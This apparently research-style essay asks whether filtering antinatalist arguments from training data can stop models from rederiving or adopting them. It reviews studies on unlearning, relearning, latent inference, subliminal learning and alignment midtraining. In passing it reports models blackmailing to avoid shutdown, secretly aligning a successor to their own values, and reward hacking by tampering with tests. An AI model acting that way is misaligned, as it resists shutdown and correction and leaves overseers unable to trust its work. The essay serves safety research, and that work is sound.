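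That quiz wouldn't test whether the model could derive the argument. The Asymmetry has no empirical content to look up, unlike the safe dose of a drug, and the everyday duties behind it appear throughout ordinary text.

This weakens the most encouraging result for filtering, which is that the gap grows with model size. If Roland and colleagues are right, the gap grows because larger models learn more of what only the removed data contains. But the reasoning behind the Asymmetry can be found in the remaining data or pieced together from it. A larger filtered model would also reason better, so the gap might shrink with size. Rathi and Radford raise a related worry about dangerous knowledge, that the benefit of filtering could eventually reverse because a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few examples that slip through.

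None of these experiments used a model that could test this possibility. O'Brien and colleagues included some instruction-following examples in the final phase of training, but they did not train their models to hold conversations or reason at length, and the other language models were even smaller. Most of the tests either offered a choice of answers or measured how well a model predicted text. Such tests measure what a model has stored, which is appropriate for virology. A test of whether a model can rederive an argument would have to let it reason at length and write its own answer.

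Nobody appears to have published a study that filters a philosophical argument out of training data. The closest is a proposal to train a model on text that never mentions consciousness, which *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) traces to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Antinatalism would be easier to filter out than consciousness, since most books never mention it.

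A large laboratory could afford a study of antinatalism on the scale of *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. But models as weak as theirs would be no fairer a test than talkie, so the study would need two much stronger models, one trained with the arguments and one without.

Even then, they would measure whether the model can derive the argument, not how often it brings the argument up or how much weight it gives it. The last two are dispositions, so O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis implies that filtering would do little to change them. In that case, filtering would remove the names and dates but leave nearly everything a developer was worried about. But if Rathi and Radford's guess is right, filtering could still be worthwhile even if the model rederived the argument whenever someone asked.

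### Recognising an antinatalist argument

All of this assumes that a developer can find the arguments. Virology has thousands of technical terms that rarely occur elsewhere, yet the biology filter still made mistakes. The term list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents in one test, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. With the classifier added, the filter still removed a page about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic, a report on oil prices that mentioned a new variant of the coronavirus, and some French translation exercises.

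Antinatalism has perhaps a dozen distinctive terms, such as "antinatalism" itself and "pro-mortalism". Its other words are ordinary ones like "born", "child" and "suffer". A filter list that included "never been born" would flag the script of *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man wishes he had never been born and then learns that he was wrong.

A developer could instead have a language model judge each document by its meaning, as Clarke proposed. The judge would need a rule, and the obvious rules disagree about texts that matter:

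| Text | States an anti-human conclusion | Gives an argument that leads there | Endorses the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benatar's book | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Greek lament that it is best not to be born | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Smart's reply to Popper | Yes, as an absurdity | Yes | No |
| A leaflet for carriers of a painful inherited disease | No | One premise | No |

A filter that removes texts endorsing the conclusion would delete Sophocles but keep Smart, who explains in a few paragraphs why a ruler might have a duty to destroy humanity. Removing every text that gives the argument would delete Smart and most of Benatar's critics. Careful readers would disagree about whether Ecclesiastes endorses the conclusion, because it ranks the unborn above the living in one chapter and recommends enjoying life in others.

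Automatic filters are known to struggle with this distinction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how classifiers can mistake people who quote a hateful or false claim to oppose it for people making it. Journalists, teachers and courts also have to repeat harmful statements. Better classifiers would help a developer who wants to keep the rebuttals. But a model trained on a rebuttal learns the argument as well as the reply, so the developer first has to decide what the filter is for. The developer has to remove the rebuttals to keep the model from knowing the argument, but should probably keep them if the aim is to make the model less inclined to accept it.

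Filtering by token wouldn't guarantee that the gap lasts. A classifier can tell from the surrounding words whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program, but in an antinatalist essay, each sentence may be harmless on its own, and the argument comes only from how the sentences fit together. The filter could remove just the conclusion, but a capable model might infer it from the remaining premises.

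Missed documents would also matter more than they do in biology. A missed virology paper contains a few facts out of thousands, whereas a single antinatalist document could contain the complete argument. O'Brien and colleagues drew on a web collection of about 410 million documents. To use invented rates, suppose one in 100,000 of these argues for antinatalism, and the filter catches 98% of them but also flags 1% of everything else. It would remove about 4.1 million other documents and miss 82 of the 4,100 antinatalist ones.

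Experiments with imperfect labels suggest that filtering works much less well when it misses some of the text it is meant to remove. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The benefit of filtering fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training text and treated the rest as harmless. Their filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

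Both teams developed a method that is less affected by missed text. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, direct the labelled documents there during training, and delete that part at the end. Unlabelled documents on the same subject also tend to have most of their effect in the reserved part, so deleting it removes much of what the network learned from them. In the experiment with half the labels, this reduced the figure from 85% to 60%. Shilov and colleagues found that less of the unwanted material leaked into the rest of the network as their models grew, though the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

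The method could plausibly collect essays that mention Benatar or the Asymmetry by name, since they resemble one another. It is less likely to work on the arguments' premises. Spanish stories have their own vocabulary, but a novel in which a mother worries about passing on an illness has far more in common with other novels than with *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. Whatever the model learned from the novel would remain after the developer deleted the reserved part. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

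## How removed material returns through relearning, context and scattered hints

People who doubt filtering can cite many experiments in which removed material came back, including some where the removal seemed to have worked. Most of these aren't cases of rederivation, because either the model had kept the material all along or somebody gave it back.

### Memories that unlearning hides

Removed material returns fastest after unlearning, in which developers try to make a trained model forget something. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained a model on the Harry Potter novels and writing about them, then made it unlearn that material. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". They then trained it a little more on passages from the same material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or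 "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger" again.

Nobody could work out the name Hermione from sentences about Harry and Ron, so the model must have retained the name, and unlearning had only stopped the model from producing it.

Hu and colleagues found the same thing with hazardous biology. They made a model unlearn the subject, then trained it on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that these didn't answer any test questions. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 70 questions. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after the further training, close to its level before unlearning. They conclude that current methods suppress a model's output without reliably removing the knowledge behind it. In the tests with missing names and book titles, recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning but less often after deeper unlearning.

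The further training doesn't even have to be on a related subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and had then unlearned ten of the authors. They tried to recover those ten authors' full names. With one unlearning method, training on other facts about the same ten authors recovered none of the names, but a few steps of training on the names of different authors brought them back. The successful questions had the same form as the missing ones ("What is the full name of the author born in ...?"). Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing that leads up to a name, so training on that phrasing restored the names as well. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, training on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text worked about as well as training on passages about the characters.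 Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning largely prevented these recoveries.

A model that had unlearned antinatalism might therefore recover Benatar's argument while training on essays about the ethics of eating meat. This would look like rederivation to anyone who didn't know the model had learned the argument before.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains such recoveries mathematically. Unlearning makes a model less likely to give answers that express the knowledge, but it may not remove what the model learned from the original text. Training on related text can then make those answers likely again. The explanation covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning (a short round of further training), whereas a model would normally learn about antinatalism in pretraining.

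A filtered model has no hidden memory to recover, except of text that the filter missed. This is presumably why unrelated text restored nothing in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models. The speed of relearning is a good reason to prefer filtering to unlearning, but it is very little evidence about whether a model could rebuild an argument it had never read.

### What a model recovers without a memory

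*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) measures hidden memory and inference separately. It studies models of knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". These models aren't language models; they represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use the numbers to rank possible facts by plausibility.

The team made one model unlearn about 27,000 facts, a tenth of the graph, and trained another from scratch without them. Both models then received the same further training on true facts, none of them from the deleted set. The measure of failure, which the team calls leakage, is

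leakage = (rise in the unlearned model's score on the deleted facts) − (rise in the retrained model's score).

If the unlearned model gains 10 points and the retrained model gains 4 (invented figures), the leakage is 6 points. The subtraction is necessary because the retrained model was never trained on the deleted facts, so it can only have inferred the ones it recovers from other facts.

One existing unlearning method looked nearly as good as retraining at first. But in its worst case, further training restored 76% of the knowledge that the deletion should have removed, beyond what the retrained model recovered. Fazel and colleagues designed a method that anticipates further training, and it reduced this figure to about 38%.

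For filtering, the retrained model's own gain is more interesting than the leakage, because it is a simple form of rederivation. The size of this gain depends on the material. Fazel and colleagues note that a language model retrained without the invented authors recovers none of their names from harmless further training. Invented names are arbitrary, but facts in a graph help predict one another. For example, a film's country is easy to guess from its director, cast and language.

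In antinatalism, Benatar's name is arbitrary, but the claim that a childless couple has wronged nobody is much more like the film's country.

The same comparison would work for antinatalism. Researchers could take one model that had unlearned the arguments and another whose training data had been filtered to exclude them, and train both on ordinary essays about ethics. If the filter had missed nothing, the second model must have rederived any anti-human argument it began to produce. If the first model produced more of these arguments than the second, the difference would be due to memory.

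### Arguments that arrive in the prompt

Even perfect removal doesn't stop a user from putting the material back. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) shows why with an example. In it, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who wants a model never to reason about tigers can delete every text about them, but can't delete the concepts of bigness and stripes, because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, under any name, and the model can reason about it.

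Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and answers. They ran no experiments, but their reasoning applies to the Asymmetry, because a model needs its premises to give nursing advice and answer questions about criminal law.

Whether this counts as rederivation depends on how much the user supplies. In the tiger example, the user combines the pieces. For most of history, people seem to have found combining the premises harder than finding them, so a user who describes the Asymmetry has already done the difficult part for the model. If a user asked only whether it is wrong to have children, and a filtered model replied with both halves of the Asymmetry and a reason for them, the model would have derived the argument.

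O'Brien and colleagues tested the easier case, in which the prompt contains the answer. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked it to choose questions that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could still read and use facts that filtering had removed.

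The team also tried circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles how a model processes text on a chosen subject. This made models less able to answer correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. No model's safeguards withstood further training on biology combined with an abstract in the prompt.

Circuit breaking would be a poor defence against antinatalism. The treated model would be useless to a student writing an essay on Benatar, and it would be as bad at refuting him as at agreeing with him.

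O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that can search the web adds little danger if the dangerous information is easy to find, since people could find it without the model. This makes sense for concerns about what people will do with the information, but it doesn't address the argument's effect on the model itself.

A deployed model with a search tool is almost certain to encounter antinatalism. A question about the ethics of having children could easily lead it to Benatar's book or one of the many replies, and some users will paste in the argument to ask what the model thinks. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day and an antinatalist text turns up in one of every 100,000 (both figures are invented). Its models would read such a text 100 times a day, whether or not they could derive the argument themselves.

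Re-encounter also skips the first two of the four stages, since a model doesn't have to derive an argument it has just read. Re-encounter therefore probably matters more than rederivation for a product connected to the web. Someone who thinks filtering is moot could make a stronger case by pointing to search engines than by pointing to how short the arguments are.

An argument in a prompt normally affects only that conversation. It lasts longer if the product keeps notes between conversations, or if the developer trains the next model on the transcripts. The developer can control both, and can also screen search results, though this makes the product somewhat less useful. Reading an argument once, in a passage a user supplies, may also affect a model differently from training on thousands of documents that endorse it.

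### Inference from scattered hints

*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, says that a model can't generate information missing from its pretraining text unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This is true of an invented author's name, but the claim is too strong for information that a model could infer from the remaining text.

The best-known evidence is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model could reconstruct censored knowledge from hints spread across many documents. The researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless labels such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction from the labelled city to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no single statement identified the labelled city.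 When asked which cities the labels stood for, with none of the statements in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. In a multiple-choice test about local food, with wrong answers drawn from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

In other tasks, the model had to combine pieces of evidence that each revealed almost nothing. In one, models were trained on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' stated answers were often wrong, but the researchers could use the probabilities the models gave to each answer to identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

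The model did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. It had apparently made the inference during training, where no one could observe its reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models.

This is the closest laboratory parallel to rebuilding a filtered argument, but GPT-3.5 had already read a great deal about Paris. It only had to work out which familiar city the label stood for, whereas a model trained without antinatalism would have to form an idea it had never encountered. The functions task came a little closer to this, because models learned to write out rules such as "add 883" from examples of inputs and outputs, and few texts are likely to have discussed that particular rule. But adding a number is a familiar kind of operation, and the models struggled with rules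 that combined multiplication and addition.

The hints were also far more concentrated than those in ordinary text. Every training document was about the hidden fact, and inferring the fact made the documents easier to predict. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make similar inferences in a situation that mattered for safety.

Ordinary text might give a model some reason to infer the Asymmetry, because people often act on it without stating it. A model that had picked up this pattern would predict such text slightly better. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models could describe a behaviour that their training examples showed without describing. A filtered model might likewise be able to state the pattern if asked. It would still have to combine that judgement with something else to reach Narveson's reason for it or Vetter's conclusion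 that it is better to have no children.

### Why combining two facts can fail

Combining facts is harder for models than one might expect. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact. The researchers then asked them where Russ's spouse was born and required an immediate answer.

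| How the model learned the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | No better than chance |
| Both invented, in the same document | Better than chance |
| One invented, the other known from pretraining | About 20% |

When the models could write out the intermediate step ("the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing"), they did well even when combining two invented facts from separate documents. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model stores "Hay" in one form as the answer to a question about Russ but needs it in another form to look up where Hay was born, and that writing the name down converts it.

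The second row of the table is good news for filtering. Removing antinatalist essays leaves the premises scattered across separate documents, and according to these results, scattered facts are the ones a model is least able to combine without writing out its reasoning. But filtering gives much less protection against a model that reasons in writing, since such a model can combine the premises as it writes.

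*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the failure in a small model trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The model learned every individual fact and was shown how to combine some of them. It could handle new combinations if it had practised using the second fact as a second step, but it failed, however long it was trained, if it had only learned that fact on its own. For such facts, the upper layers of the network had learned to pass on a finished answer rather than look one up from an intermediate result. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers sent the model's output through the same layers a second time.

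So the limit comes partly from how people build the models, and a different design could remove it. It may also affect reasoning from moral premises less than reasoning from facts such as birthplaces. People often use the rule against causing misery as a step in reasoning, so ordinary training text contains many examples of it. The principle that an act is wrong only if it fails some actual person probably appears less often as a step, though people do rely on it when they excuse an act by saying "nobody got hurt".

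These experiments tested small models or models from 2024, and Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap was smaller for larger models on questions about real people. The researchers also asked a question every time. A model that can combine two facts to work out where Russ's spouse was born may never do so without being asked.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these cases a fact or an argument comes back, but a disposition can return without either. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, one model passes a preference to another through data that doesn't mention that preference.

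In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard procedure. For example, they tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction about wolves, on 10,000 of the sequences and ask for its favourite animal. Before this training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

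The effect can be very large, but it depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what it is. These are the results for two students, each with the training settings that gave the strongest effect:

| System prompt during training | Same prompt in the test | No system prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen ..." | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT ..." | 97.9% | 13.0% |

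When the researchers tested the second student with the Qwen prompt, it mentioned wolves in only 0.9% of its answers. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Even with LoRA, it appeared for some animals and not others, and Nief and colleagues could not produce it in Llama 3.1. They call it a fragile artefact and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

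Other work suggests that the effect is somewhat broader. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model. It also reports that Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a wide range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may also acquire a trait that is related to the teacher's but not identical. For example, a teacher that likes emerald green might produce a student that likes a similar colour. Nobody seems to have shown that values behave in the same way, but if they do, a teacher with antinatalist views might produce a student that is merely pessimistic about human life.

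The student may not acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the earlier studies used teachers that liked the thing in question, so a student that often names owls might have learned to favour owls or only to bring them up. With an anti-human argument, a preference would affect whether the model accepts it, while a tendency to bring it up would affect only how often the model mentions it.

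Subliminal learning isn't rederivation, since a list of three-digit numbers contains no premises to reason from. It matters for filtering because Antonio Clarke and Elon Musk both proposed having a model rewrite training text. That model would have been trained on the unfiltered literature. If this had given it a slight leaning towards antinatalism, its rewritten text could pass the leaning on to the new model even if no sentence mentioned having children.

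The risk is probably small in pretraining, where developers adjust all of a new model's parameters and usually start from scratch instead of from a copy of the rewriting model. But Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models when the text covered a very wide range of subjects, as rewritten pretraining text does. A developer could avoid the problem by deleting borderline passages instead of rewriting them, but would lose more harmless text.

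## What removing text does to a model's behaviour

Filtering might change what a model does with an argument even if the model can rebuild it or a user pastes it in, because models learn tendencies as well as facts from text. Removing stories about rebellious computers wouldn't stop a model from thinking of rebellion, but it might make the model less likely to rebel when a prompt casts it as the computer.

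As nobody seems to have filtered an anti-human argument out of training text, the closest experiments mostly concern text about AI.

### Filtering text about AI

The best evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, the team filtered out any document that mentioned a name such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". This blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text. Much of that was harmless, because the team cared more about catching all the relevant documents than about keeping the harmless ones.

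Another model was trained on all the ordinary text plus documents in which an AI behaves well when a lot is at stake. These documents made up about 1% of its training text. A third model was given about as many documents in which the AI behaves badly. Language models wrote both sets in the style of news articles, research papers, film plots and so on.

The team then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or it can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values, which would preserve "continuity of purpose". For 2,671 of the questions, the extra documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the training text. These are the percentages of misaligned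 answers:

| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |

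All the models had the same post-training. The last two columns show results from tests where the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

The questions describe both options in full, including the reason an AI might have for choosing the bad one. The models therefore didn't have to derive or remember anything, yet the training text still affected how often they chose the bad option. Filtering out an argument that a model can rebuild would matter only if it affected the model's choices in this way.

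Filtering alone had a moderate effect, and post-training reduced it. On the matched questions, filtering cut misaligned answers by about a third before post-training and about a sixth afterwards. On the held-out questions, it cut them by nearly a half before and about a quarter afterwards. Adding good examples cut misaligned answers by more than 70% in every case, and filtering on top of that lowered the rate by only a few more percentage points.

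Part of the filter's benefit may also come from small models' tendency to choose an option because of its position. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%. They found that the unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which would have pulled its score up towards 50%. They could not afford to train several copies of each model, so it is hard to say how much the scores would vary by chance.

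The filtered model did worse on a personality test, choosing more answers that indicate narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the unfiltered model did. The team suspects that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random. Post-training removed most of these differences. Filtering also didn't protect against bad training later. When the team trained the finished models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all of them began giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

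The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI behaved better after post-training than the one that hadn't. Timing seems to matter, because when the team held the bad examples back until the last tenth of training or later, the models gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after post-training.

### The same documents in a stronger model

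In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers used midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI. A second trained on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

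On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller still on the held-out questions.

The researchers also ran seven tests of how the copies behaved in conversation. The "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same on five of them. On the other two, the good copy was less willing to blackmail someone who was about to replace it, and the bad copy did better on a set of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the copy that had skipped midtraining. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories ended.

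In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tasks were coding problems that nobody could solve without cheating. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

The two studies agree where they overlap. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for realistic agent tasks, so they could not test whether the effect carries over to such tasks. The amount of text is probably not the main reason for the different results. In one version of the earlier experiment, 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end of training were enough to cut misaligned answers to about 9% after post-training. However, o4-mini had presumably been trained on far more ordinary text beforehand, which would dilute the extra documents. It also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Outside the two-option questions,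 more of this practice changed the models' alignment more than the choice of documents did. That fits the AI Futures Project's view that post-training matters more than pretraining.

The most important difference for filtering is that OpenAI only added text. All three copies had already been trained on the internet's text about computers that kill people. Adding more stories late in training may do little to such a model, but this is weak evidence about a model that never saw the original text. However, if reinforcement learning outweighs the effect of adding stories, it may well outweigh the effect of removing them too.

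Anthropic had more success when it trained models on documents explaining the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a scenario where an AI can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the documents about principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. Unlike OpenAI's, that training aimed at harmlessness, which may have helped the benefit last.

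Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of these scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude. They think that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model acts the way its pretraining text led it to expect an AI to act. If so, filtering would matter most in unusual situations the developer didn't think to train for.

### From stories about AI to arguments about people

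All of these studies examine how a model trained on many descriptions of what AIs do behaves when a prompt identifies it as an AI. Benatar's book contains no such descriptions. The results would apply to it only if a model learned an opinion from text about people and then expressed or acted on that opinion as an AI assistant.

Some of Tice and colleagues' other results suggest that this kind of transfer is limited. They added a happy, steadfast AI companion to out-of-copyright novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories did far less to reduce misaligned answers than documents about situations like those in the questions. If stories about a loyal AI do little to stop a model from deceiving its developers, an essay on the harm of being born may do little to make it hostile to people. However, Anthropic's stories did transfer to new situations, even though many of them were only about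 difficult conversations with users. Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models may have been too weak to generalise from novels.

The evidence applies much more directly to Metzinger's scenario, in which a superintelligence concludes that it should end humanity for humanity's own good, because that scenario describes what an AI does. The blocklist would almost certainly have removed it, since "superintelligence" is one of its terms, but would have left most of Benatar's work in place. A developer following the evidence closely would worry less about philosophy than about fiction and essays in which a machine acts on that philosophy.

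Quantity is another obstacle. The blocklist flagged nearly a tenth of the pretraining text, and the added documents included about 2,800 for each matched question. Openly antinatalist writing must be a tiny fraction of the web, so removing it could have a much smaller effect than removing nearly everything about AI, perhaps too small to measure. Casual remarks that people are a plague on the planet are more common, but removing those would also remove much environmental writing.

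The closest experiment involving a moral view is about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 invented reports that linked compassion for animals with good results in many fields. The reports contained no instructions to care about animals. The model then scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about them, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. It also showed more compassion towards people, whom the reports hadn't mentioned.

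This shows that a model can learn a moral attitude from documents that don't argue for it. But the reports were also partly about AI, since they included the claim that helpful and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy. The comparison was uneven too, because the model trained on reports learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the other. Its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added the attitude after pretraining, which may make it easier to remove than one learned from the start. Still, if ordinary post-training erases an antinatalist leaning just as easily, filtering the training data will make little difference to the finished model.

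### When bad text helps

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis about facts and dispositions. In some experiments, filtering out bad text has made behaviour worse.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These are the scores on one test, from 0 to 100, where higher is worse:

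| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means finding the pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the model away from it as it generates text. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic before steering but much easier to correct. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it can keep separate, so its representation of a concept that is rare in the training data overlaps with those of other concepts. More examples make the representation more distinct, so a developer can suppress it without damaging much else.

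The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text. Antinatalism makes up far less than 10% of any normal training set, so even an unfiltered model might not have a clean concept of antinatalism to suppress. A developer who wanted this benefit would probably have to add antinatalist text as well as keep what is already there.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared removing harmful text with explaining it. They scored web pages for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. Each model then had safety training followed by a short course of school mathematics, which tends to wear safety training away. Finally, the researchers measured how often the models went along with harmful requests:

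| Pretraining text | Harmful requests granted |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus unsafe pages rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons drawn from those requests | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest pages did worse because it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. The five-point difference isn't large, and keeping only the safest pages is much cruder than removing one philosophical position. The improvement from adding explanations is more convincing.

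A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found that before post-training, models that had read only safe text throughout were the least safe. With the usual way of generating text, the safest models had read only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and then the rewritten pages and refusals as well. A developer could likewise hold back antinatalist arguments at first and introduce them later with replies. The replies seem essential, since the models that read stories of bad AI late in training came out worse.

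A model without context may also misjudge what it comes across later. One critic of filtering gives the example of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a reward, perhaps by tampering with the tests its code is supposed to pass. A model that had never read about reward hacking would probably try it less often. But if it discovered the trick anyway and training rewarded it, it would be more likely to become misaligned as a result and less likely to correct itself, because filtering would also have removed most of what people have written about which AI behaviour is good or bad. Similarly, a filtered model that worked out Benatar's table for itself wouldn't know that philosophers had criticised it for decades.

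Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's earlier training changes what it learns from later text. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about why one might prefer certain cheeses. One set appealed to affordability and the other to American patriotism. Both models were then trained on the same conversations expressing those cheese preferences. The first model came to favour affordable things in general, and the second came to favour American things. Similarly, a model trained on text that presents antinatalism as a disputed position in ethics might learn something different from a new antinatalist essay than a model with no earlier training on the subject.

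Tice and colleagues' filter worked, but they don't want developers to rely on it. They judge that its small benefit on top of good examples doesn't justify the trouble and the loss of useful text. They have also said they don't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because a model that knew little about misalignment would be worse at helping researchers and advising the public about the risks. They do see a case for filtering particular items, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, but these are facts, which filters handle well.

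### Whether to keep the rebuttals

A widely used model will eventually encounter antinatalism, so its developer also has to decide whether to train it on the rebuttals beforehand.

Several of the experiments suggest that a model does better if it has seen someone consider a bad idea and reject it for good reasons. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* often showed an AI weighing the harmful option before rejecting it. Anthropic's researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had a chance to do something unethical and didn't take it. This only reduced misbehaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a person facing a dilemma.

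These results suggest that rebuttals that give reasons would work better than bare assurances that life is worth living. But the results are about what an AI should do, and antinatalist essays are mostly meant to change what readers believe.

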